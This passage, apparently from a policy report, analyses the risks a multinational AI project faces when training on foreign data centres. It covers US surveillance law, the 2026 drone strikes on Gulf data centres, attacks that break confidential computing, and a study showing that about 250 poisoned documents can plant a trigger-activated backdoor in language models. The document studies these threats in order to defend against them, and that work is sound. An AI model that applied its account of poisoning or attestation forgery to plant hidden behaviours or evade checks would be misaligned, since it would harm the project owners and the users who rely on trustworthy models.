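American intelligence agencies have a separate power that does not depend on any crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets them compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence draw up procedures for choosing targets. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approves these procedures for up to a year but does not review each target. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net article *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

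The court had approved collection on counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. An AI project that several foreign governments run together would fit easily into the foreign governments category, though this does not show that the United States would target it.

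In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. The definition already covered phone companies, email services and cloud providers. It now also covers other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. CyberScoop reports that critics argued this could greatly expand surveillance. According to press reports at the time, Congress made the change because the secret court had ruled that a data centre company fell outside the old definition. The change matters for colocation, where a project puts its own chips in a landlord's building. The landlord has no passwords and no copy of the files, so a CLOUD Act order would get little from it. But it has access to the equipment, and an American landlord might now have to let an agency in.

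Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire. The secret surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March. Companies must still comply with directives but can challenge them before that court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

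Congress may well restore the power before then. The government says section 702 supplies material for over 60% of the president's daily briefing, as Michigan Public (2026) reported when the power lapsed. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), supporters hope to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, though as of 18 November nobody had settled whether the bill would include it. Civil liberties groups want a warrant requirement in return, but only for searches of Americans' communications, so it would not help a foreign project.

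It might not gain much from a permanent lapse either. Without section 702, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect most foreigners much better, but FISA's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and the organisations they direct and control, so a project founded by treaty would meet the test almost automatically.

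### What an order could take from a training run

The OVHcloud order covered only account records. For a training project, similar records would show who logged in and from where, how many chips the project rented, and for how long. A rival government could use them to estimate the size of the training run and perhaps guess when the model would be ready, but it could not copy the model or learn how it was trained. Logs written by the project's own software, such as a record of how the errors fell during training, would reveal more. Investigators would probably need a warrant for those because they are the customer's files.

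The same goes for the weights, the training data and the code. Training a model is not a crime, so a warrant would need some other basis. For instance, prosecutors might suspect the project of stealing an American developer's trade secrets, or of training on answers it had improperly collected from an American model. The weights might then be evidence.

Section 702 requires no such suspicion, but it is less suited to taking a model. Agencies choose targets by email address or phone number, which works better for collecting researchers' conversations than for copying a terabyte of weights. Those conversations could still be valuable, since researchers discuss their methods and send each other code. Stored files can be obtained too. Apple lists cloud content, such as photos and device backups, among the things a FISA court order can require. The public does not know whether an agency has ever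 used section 702 to copy files from a rented AI cluster.

These powers threaten the project's confidentiality because they let governments obtain information. Neither the CLOUD Act nor section 702 authorises a government to alter a model or stop a run.

A supplier can hand over only what it has, and encryption can make most of that useless. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal received a subpoena in an American criminal case and provided the dates of an account's creation and last connection, which was all it had. A training project could get some of the same protection by encrypting its files before it uploads them and keeping the only keys at home. The supplier would then hold scrambled data and the account records, which encryption does not hide. The keys have to be out of the supplier's reach. Cloud companies also sell "customer-managed" keys that stay in the company's systems,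 and a court might order the company to use them.

Encryption works well for old checkpoints, backups and training data in storage. It works much less well during the run, because the machines must decrypt the data and the weights to compute with them. For the 73 days of the South Korean run, the current weights would have been readable in the computers' memory, and anyone who controlled the underlying software or could touch the hardware might have copied them. There are ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a run of this size. Chips with confidential computing are designed to protect data in use, and their value depends on how well they withstand attack.

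It is also unclear whether the law could make a supplier copy a run in progress. The CLOUD Act covers data that the supplier already has or controls, and a court might not count the temporary contents of a rented machine's memory as such data. Section 702 is more worrying because a directive can require any assistance necessary for the collection.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

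A data centre at home reduces the danger from foreign courts only if its operator is also out of their reach. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a foreign company runs a country's data centres. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the answers were unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. After reviewing the data by hand, they counted 775 projects in 123 countries, some running and some only planned, with a total reported investment of $360 billion.

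The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. The AI columns below cover projects that reportedly had AI applications.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
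|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but many of the expensive ones. Chinese companies run far less by value, and their share outside China is only 1%. The researchers think they probably missed some Chinese projects because information on them is scarce.

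The biggest gap in the data is the last row, which covers unidentified operators. The American share of value would stay at 48% if none of them were American and rise to 84% if all of them were. Where the operator is known, the share is about 75%, so Richardson and colleagues suggest that 48% may be an underestimate. It may be, but the 75% could easily be too high, because news reports nearly always name Microsoft or Amazon when they are involved, while a local contractor might go unnamed.

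They also conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value. This appears to be a small mistake, because that total adds the full Chinese 5% to the American 48%. Most of that 5% is inside China, where Chinese companies are not foreign, so the correct figure is about 49%.

Investment is a rough guide to computing power, because construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and a planned data centre may never open. Searching for "sovereign" projects probably turned up more government schemes than ordinary commercial ones. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent AI building boom.

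For these reasons, their best-known estimate needs some caution. They calculate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, made up of the 54% on American soil and 48% of the remaining 46%. The 48% figure comes from a sample, which they assume represents every data centre outside the United States, and they call the result an initial estimate. It is roughly in line with Epoch AI's finding that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, although owning a machine is not the same as operating it.

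The study establishes that foreign operation is common among projects that governments and companies present as national infrastructure. Almost half of the recorded investment is in data centres that American companies operate in other countries. The CLOUD Act may reach customers' files in many of these centres, but it will not in all of them. For example, the study counts Equinix among the American operators, but Equinix mainly rents out space and would often have no files to hand over.

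A shared project might look more closely at the exceptions. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some may have an unannounced American operator. Every AI project in the study that disclosed its chips used American designs.

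## Data centres as military targets: the 2026 strikes in the Gulf

Sanctions and court orders act on the company behind a data centre, but in March 2026 Iran attacked data centres directly. Its drones damaged three that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), no state had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in a military campaign before. In mid-November AWS still listed its service in both countries as disrupted, and some customers had permanently lost files.

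### The strikes on Amazon's sites

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. The most detailed record of what happened at the data centres is the public status log of AWS (2026), which the company at first updated every few hours.

At about 4:30 pm on 1 March, Emirati time, "objects" struck one of the data centres and started a fire. (The Next Web puts the strike before dawn, perhaps because the log uses Pacific time.) Firefighters cut the building's mains and backup power while they put the fire out. AWS told customers to use its other sites in the country and expected recovery to take several hours. About seventeen hours later, on the morning of 2 March, a second Emirati site lost power, and a site in Bahrain failed within minutes of it.

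AWS first attributed the damage to drones early on 3 March, Gulf time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that two drones had hit the Emirati buildings directly and one had come down close to the site in Bahrain. The near miss still put the Bahrain site out of action. AWS listed structural damage and broken power supplies, and water used to fight the fires did further damage in some places. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages.

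### Why spare sites did not help

Cloud companies expect individual data centres to fail sometimes, so they divide a region such as the UAE into availability zones, which are separate sites that back one another up. AWS had three zones in the UAE. Its main storage service can lose any one zone completely and keep working, as it did after the first strike. After a second zone failed, the service often could not store or return files, and customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region.

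The design works well against accidents. Suppose each zone is down one day a year, independently of the others. The chance that two particular zones are both down on a given day is then 1 in 365 × 365, or about 1 in 133,000. Three zones make three possible pairs, so two zones should be down together on roughly one day in 44,000, or once in 120 years. But failures aren't independent when someone attacks the company's sites on purpose, as Iran did when it disabled two zones in less than a day.

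Customers are responsible for making their own copies outside the region, as Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Some were not allowed to, because data-residency rules often require banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf to keep their data inside the country. Those customers could either break the rules or wait for the local sites to come back, which took a very long time.

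### A recovery that has not happened

AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from hours to "at least a day" on 2 March and to several months by 30 April. On 24 March AWS confirmed a further disruption in Bahrain after more drone attacks, without giving the location or the damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In April a second Bahraini zone failed, and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable.

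On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in the Emirati zone that was struck first. It was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones. Money was presumably not the obstacle, since Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The company is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. It may be unwilling to rebuild quickly in a place that could be attacked again.

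Most customers recovered by restoring backups in other regions or copying out data they could still reach. In Bahrain they had about a month to do this between the first zone's failure and the second's, and AWS had urged them from the start to leave.

### Who supplies what at Stargate UAE

Amazon's Gulf sites mostly served ordinary businesses. The UAE is also building one of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, and Iran has threatened it by name. The UAE and US governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the arrangement a government-to-government framework. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that should cost about $30 billion.

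The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company is hard to separate from the state. American companies supply most of the rest. The middle column of this table follows The Next Web's account, and the last column is an inference from it.

| Party | What it provides | What it could stop |
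|---|---|---|
| G42 | Land, construction and finance | Power, cooling and entry to the site |
| Nvidia | Chips | Further deliveries, repairs and software updates |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Spare parts and updates |
| Oracle | Cloud operation | Customers' logins and the daily running of the machines |
| OpenAI | Training and inference work | Its own use of the site |
| US government | Permission to export the chips | Further exports, and service by any of the four American companies |

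To get American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026) cites research that dates the break with China to 2023, so the UAE may already have largely done what it promised. The Commerce Department's November rule also restricts who may use the machines. If G42 wanted new chips to rent a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, the exporter would need an American licence.

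The US can enforce such conditions because it controls the chips that have yet to arrive. The buildings finished so far have a capacity of 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned five gigawatts. If the UAE broke its promises, it could lose the other 96%. US leverage should weaken as the campus fills up but would not disappear, because chips go out of date within a few years and Oracle would still run the machines.

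The UAE also has leverage, since it could switch off the electricity. It would need a very strong reason to do so, because it would be left with an idle campus and get no more chips. Each side can hurt the other, which probably makes both more careful, but this would give little protection to a third party that rented machines there. A Canadian and French project, for example, could lose its computers because of a dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi in which it had no say.

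### Iran's threat and the new plan

On 3 April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video in which an officer, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened the campus with "complete and utter annihilation". Iran would attack if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The safety of the site therefore depended on a decision in Washington about targets in Iran, and neither G42 nor any future customer had much influence over that decision.

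The video included a map of the supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. The base might bring better air defences to the area, but it also gives Iran another reason to attack there.

Iran has apparently not carried out the threat, though reports of damage from this war need some care. On 2 April it claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Dubai's media office denied it the same day. The denial may not settle the matter. DW notes that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that the Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. A customer abroad could have trouble finding out what state its machines were in.

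The UAE began to rethink the campus soon after the first attacks. Reuters' sources expected most of it to become a network of smaller sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision or what the changes would cost.

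Work on the first phase has continued. In December 2026 G42's data centre company finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and started commissioning, the testing before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was also preparing the next phase. Nagraj (2026) adds in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developer is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman. The war has had some effect on building work in the country, because the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz delayed hardware deliveries, but it has not stopped the programme. Sebastian Sons, a researcher at the German think tank CARPO, told DW that the UAE had invested too much in AI to turn back.

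### What a training run would lose

A bank that loses a data centre can usually restart on ordinary machines somewhere else, but a training project usually can't, because it needs scarce chips and nobody keeps a second cluster of them as a spare. The project's staff can still copy its checkpoints as often as they like.

Suppose a run like the South Korean one saves a checkpoint every six hours and sends it to another country, and a drone destroys the cluster on day 40 of 73. The latest checkpoint would be at most six hours old, and three on average. If its copy was still in transit, the project would have to go back to the one before. Sending a copy takes under two hours, so the project would lose less than eight hours of work, under half a percent of the run. If all the checkpoints had been in the same building as the cluster, it could have lost forty days.

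The model still needs 33 days of training, so the project has to find chips. If it can rent the same number somewhere else, it might be running again within days or weeks. If it finds only a third as many, the remaining work will take about 99 days. For a much larger run, there may be nothing suitable to rent, and the project would have to wait until someone builds a new cluster. G42 took about nineteen months from announcing the campus to completing its first two buildings, and it was still testing them. After a wait like that, the six hours hardly matter. Other developers would have released better models by then, and the half-trained one might no longer be worth finishing.

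Storing checkpoints elsewhere thus protects the work very well but does almost nothing to prevent delays. It is also cheap, so a project has little excuse for not doing it. The project would also need copies of its code and training data. Ten trillion tokens of text take up perhaps 40 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit line could carry in about nine hours, and the project would have to send most of that only once.

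The copies should go to a country that the same war is unlikely to reach. Sites in the UAE and Bahrain failed within minutes of each other, even though the two are separate states with their own AWS regions, so Bahrain would have been a poor backup for a training run in the UAE. AWS advised its customers to move to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific region. Members that wrote a strict residency rule into their treaty to stop partners and outsiders from reading the checkpoints could end up in the same position as the Gulf banks. A better rule would allow encrypted copies abroad and keep the keys at home, in more than one building.

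### The four risks on Brookings' list

The strikes prompted the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to start a series of papers on AI data centres abroad. The first, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), is concerned about American developers putting their best computers in places like the Gulf, whereas the Blueprint is concerned about other countries' dependence on American companies. Most of the paper's reasoning applies to any group that places its computers in someone else's country.

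Brookings lists theft and sabotage together. Foreign spies, criminals or the site's own employees might steal the weights, damage the equipment, or gain hidden access and manipulate the AI systems. They might also steal chips, though the WSE-3 from the American company Cerebras is much harder to carry off than a single H100, which is small enough to smuggle. These threats include the confidentiality and integrity risks in the Blueprint. All of this can happen at home too, where an employee can also take a bribe, but a host state that wants to help the thief can make it far easier.

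Jurisdictional risk is the risk that the host government will use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates. Brookings warns that even close allies have legal powers and intelligence services that don't always serve American interests. OVHcloud's dispute in Ontario shows that allies can clash over data, although none of the servers concerned were in Canada.

A country that keeps a large share of its computers abroad gradually becomes dependent on the host, because data centres are expensive and hard to move. The host gains influence that it might use in a dispute years later. Brookings compares this dependence to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. It adds that the United States might have to promise to defend the sites. A group of middle-sized states renting computers in the Gulf could hardly make such a promise,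 and would have to rely on whatever protection the host and its allies provided.

The remaining risk is physical attack, which the Blueprint's footnote omits. A host can agree by contract or treaty not to cut off access, but it can't guarantee that a third country won't send drones. An order cutting off access can also end, as the Fable order did after eighteen days, but a cluster destroyed by fire can't be recovered.

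Brookings is doubtful about how far protection can go. An attacker can make the chips useless without hitting them, by destroying the transformers, generators or cooling. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not hold against a long series of cheap drones, and an underground hall still needs electricity from outside. One analyst quoted by The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone could disable. That exaggerates what one small drone can do, but investors will either want a higher return from a site within range of a war or not invest.

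The paper addresses which work should go to which country, and under what conditions. It gives no probabilities and does not conclude that sites abroad are unacceptable. Training is easier to place than a chatbot, which has to be near its users to answer quickly. A training run has no users, so the project can choose a location for its safety and electricity supply. The Gulf offers cheap energy and a great deal of capital, so a project that didn't need the capital would have less reason to go there.

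### What made the sites targets

American ownership seems to have been part of the reason for the strikes. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations. In March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of possible targets that included the Gulf offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By early April the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets. But the buildings were in the Emirates and Bahrain, and local banks and passengers suffered much of the disruption. Foreign ownership therefore endangered the host countries as well as the customers.

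It is hard to know how much ownership mattered. Both countries host American forces, and Iran also attacked military bases and energy plants in the Gulf. A data centre next to Al Dhafra might have been hit even if it were Emirati-owned. Iran could also have made its claim about the Bahrain site afterwards to justify the strike, since any large AWS region in the Gulf would have some American government customers or could plausibly be accused of having them.

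A shared project that owned its computers and kept them in a member state would avoid being attacked as American property, but it would still be within range of missiles. It might even look more like a military target than Amazon's sites did, because several governments would own it and some would presumably want to use the model for defence. Any member's enemy would then have a reason to attack the site, even if the host state had no quarrel with anyone. An attacker would also be taking on all the members at once, which might deter an attack, particularly if the members were already military allies.

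A data centre in a country far from likely wars, with good air defences and no foreign air base nearby, is safer than one in the Gulf, whether or not the country is a member of the project. Some non-members would be safer hosts than some members. Spreading the chips over several member countries would also limit what one strike could destroy, but would make computing somewhat slower.

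## Can hardware keep the host out? Attacks on confidential computing

The people who run a data centre control its machines, even if it is far from any war. They choose the software that starts the machines, can watch the signals between the components, and can open the case. A tenant abroad sees only what the machines send back, which a dishonest host could fake. Confidential computing is a set of chip features meant to keep the host out even while the chips work on decrypted data. The Blueprint's signatories accepted that progress of this kind might change their verdict on foreign compute. Since 2025, however, academic researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's versions several times, once with $159 of parts.

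### What the chips do

On an ordinary rented server, the host runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the computer into virtual machines for different tenants and can read all of them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two features of server processors, are supposed to take this ability away. The processor encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine with a key that stays inside the chip. It also keeps track of which memory belongs to which tenant and stops the hypervisor from tampering with it. (Intel's older SGX does something similar for a single program.)

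The tenant also needs to know that the host has switched these features on. The tenant can check this through attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its hardware and software. According to the Swiss government's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, a program can check both the protected area and the code that will run there before it loads any data.

Training mostly happens on AI chips, so the protection has to cover them too. Nvidia first sold a confidential mode with its Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, and extended it in the newer Blackwell chips. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a tenant can check that a Blackwell chip is in this mode and ready for use. The host still starts the virtual machines and assigns the chips. On machines with Nvidia's B300 chips, the host also runs the control software for the links between the chips.

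It is unclear how well any of this would work for a large training run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured training speed on a single machine with eight chips. It did not measure traffic between machines, which it describes as harder to handle in confidential mode. The South Korean run started on 1,024 chips, or 128 machines of that size.

### Checking a machine before sending it weights

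Suppose a Canadian project wants to train on protected machines abroad. Its engineers build the software and compute its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The host starts the software, and the processor computes its own fingerprint of what the host loaded. The engineers send a random number so that the host can't answer with an old report. The software on the machine creates a public and a private encryption key. The processor puts the public key, the random number, the fingerprint and its firmware version into a report and signs it with an attestation key, for which the chip's maker has issued a certificate. The AI chip produces a similar report, with a signature that traces back to Nvidia.

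The engineers check the signatures, compare the fingerprint with their own, and make sure the firmware has the latest fixes. They also check that debug mode is off, because debug mode would let the host read the memory. If every check passes, they encrypt the weights with the public key and send them through the host, which can't decrypt them.

All of this depends on the signature. Anyone who extracts an attestation key from one processor can forge a valid report for a machine with no protection. The tenant also has to trust the chipmakers, all of them American, whatever it thinks of the allegations that some chips contain remote controls. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (2026) finds that the major cloud companies keep control of critical parts of the software that the tenant has to trust, and that some intervene in the attestation itself.

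### Attacks through the memory slot

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer. A fourth followed in September 2026. The attacker needs to open the server briefly and control its ordinary software, both of which a host can do. The table draws on SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* for WireTap and on the Belgian university KU Leuven for Battering RAM. For the other two attacks, it draws on the research teams' own accounts, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR4 and DDR5 are generations of memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

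| Attack | Memory | Products | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | On TDX, protected memory and forged reports |

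WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. The servers always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, so an observer can work out which values stand for which data, much as repeated words help break a simple cipher. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that security so that its server design could protect a terabyte.

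Nvidia's chips are harder to attack with an interposer because their memory is inside the chip package, so Chuang and colleagues targeted the attestation check instead. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date and used it to forge the processor's half of the check. For the other half, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. The check passed, although the AI software was running unprotected. A project that trusted such a check would have sent its weights to a machine that the host could read freely.

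None of the teams attacked a training run. The AI applications in the TEE.fail work were a tool for hosting programmers' notebooks and a chatbot interface. In a cluster of 128 machines, the loss from one false machine would depend on how the project divides the model among them. In some arrangements every machine handles all the weights during each training step, so one false machine would be enough to steal them all, while in others the thief would get only some of them.

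### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) took the same position and noted that it had published the limits of its encryption in 2021. An optional mode on Intel's newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but the company has indicated that no software update can change the encryption itself. AMD has made at least one exception, providing fixes dated December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, as an extra layer of defence (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

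The security writer Bruce Schneier objects to this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that these features should stop. The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents from a reputable company and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest remote administrator. But it excludes the case that matters most to a multinational project, in which the host is the adversary or has to obey one. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to install an interposer. Section 702 might compel an American host to provide such access.

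Confidential computing still offers some protection against a host. An attacker has to visit the machine, which more people would witness than an administrator copying a file from their desk. An ordinary court order to the supplier would yield only encrypted data, even while the program is running.

### New attacks in 2026

Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop changes what the processor reads. The interposer makes the memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps using the old data, which still decrypts correctly and triggers no alarm. On Intel's TDX, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and put everything back, and its attestation report still looked normal. They also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one. Intel's optional stronger mode prevents the copying but not the false fingerprint. According to The Hacker News'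 *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system and not just read from it.

Other attacks need no interposer, so a host could carry them out without sending anyone to the machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected signals inside AMD processors so that the protection never started properly. They could then read and alter a tenant's memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same by another route. Skyfall, made public with Mior in November, recovers traces of protected data from inside the processor. Researchers argued in April that a malicious host can infer secrets on Intel processors from the way a protected program uses memory. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that careful programming prevents this.

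AMD accepts responsibility for fixing the vulnerabilities behind the software attacks, but the fixes arrive slowly. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall date from 12 August, but that server makers would not get the complete firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The host then has to install it, so a tenant would need to refuse machines still running the old version.

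Attackers can also exploit the connection between the tenant and the machine. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes diversion attacks, in which the tenant checks a genuine machine but encrypts its data for a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Willems, Brighindi and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, trace the problem to checks made while the two sides are still setting up the connection, and warn that the attack does not require physical access.

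ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure a whole system. That seems right, and the assessment may even be too favorable for a training run, since the agency is advising on ordinary cloud use.

### How little data it takes to plant a hidden behaviour

A host that gets into the machines could also alter the model. For example, it could add documents to the training data to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't contain the phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

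In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

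The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers counted the attack as a success if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. The increases exceeded 200.

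If the same number sufficed for a model like the South Korean one, about one token in 24 million would be poisoned. A host would have to add a few megabytes to some 40 terabytes, which nobody would notice from the file sizes. This is an extrapolation, since the South Korean model has about forty times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment.

Gibberish is also harmless, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure during training. In smaller experiments, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and taught finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage. But they did not plant anything as subtle as a habit of writing insecure code for one country's ministries, which is closer to what a hostile government might want. Further training on clean data also slowly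 weakened the German backdoor.

The experiment is weak evidence against foreign compute in particular. Training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents, so a project that uses its own computers at home has the same problem. But a host, unlike a stranger, can add documents after the project has finished filtering its data, choose when in the run they go in, or change the weights directly. The experiment shows that a host adding documents would need very few. It is still unknown whether adding them could give the host real control over a model's behaviour.

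### Seals, inspectors and repeated calculations

Tamper-resistant cases could make it hard to install an interposer unnoticed. Bank payment terminals have such cases, which erase the terminal's secret keys when someone breaks in. They are harder to use in a training cluster, because its machines need cooling and frequent repairs, and each repair breaks the seal. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports on a new safeguard in the silicon of the Versal Gen 2, but this is a programmable chip, not one of the processors that confidential cloud machines use. Even in those processors, the safeguard would not help much against an interposer, which sits outside the chip.

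Chuang and colleagues mention two measures that some blockchain services are already adopting. A tenant can ask for proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors whose location it knows. Either measure would stop a stranger running a tampered server in a garage, but not a host who owns the secure data centre, unless the project has its own people there.

Those people could be inspectors. International inspectors have monitored nuclear plants with seals and cameras for decades, so the method is well established, though not for this purpose. They would need to watch closely, because installing an interposer takes minutes and there are many places to put one. TDX needs at least eight memory modules per machine, so a cluster of 128 machines has more than a thousand. Inspectors would also have to check the hardware on delivery for tampering in transit. The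 host state could expel them, but the project would then know that something was wrong and could stop the run.

A project can also check the training by repeating some of it. Anyone with a checkpoint, the data and the code can rerun the next stretch on trusted machines and see whether it leads to the next checkpoint. A 73-day run with a checkpoint every six hours has 292 such stretches. Repeating a random tenth of them would take a home cluster about a tenth the size of the rented one. A host that tampered with twenty stretches would go undetected about one time in nine. But one that tampered with a single stretch would go undetected nine times out of ten, and a single stretch can easily hold 250 poisoned documents. Later clean training seems to weaken a backdoor, so it may be better to repeat the whole final week, which is also about a tenth of the run.

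Checking a host's work by repeating it is still mostly a research method. Chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order of addition, and these differences grow over thousands of steps, so even an honest host's checkpoint may not exactly match the repeated run. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation somewhat. Repeating the work also can't reveal whether someone has copied the weights or whether the data was bad before it reached the host.

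The chips on sale in 2026 do not protect confidentiality well enough to change the Blueprint's conclusion about foreign compute, and a fix will probably have to wait for processors with better memory encryption. Integrity is closer to being solved, because the members can check the result on their own machines without trusting the host's. A project that intends to publish its weights, as the South Korean consortium did, could therefore accept a foreign host more readily than one that wants to keep its model secret, though it would still risk exposing its code and training recipe.

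## Renting with safeguards: the EU's proposed grades of cloud independence

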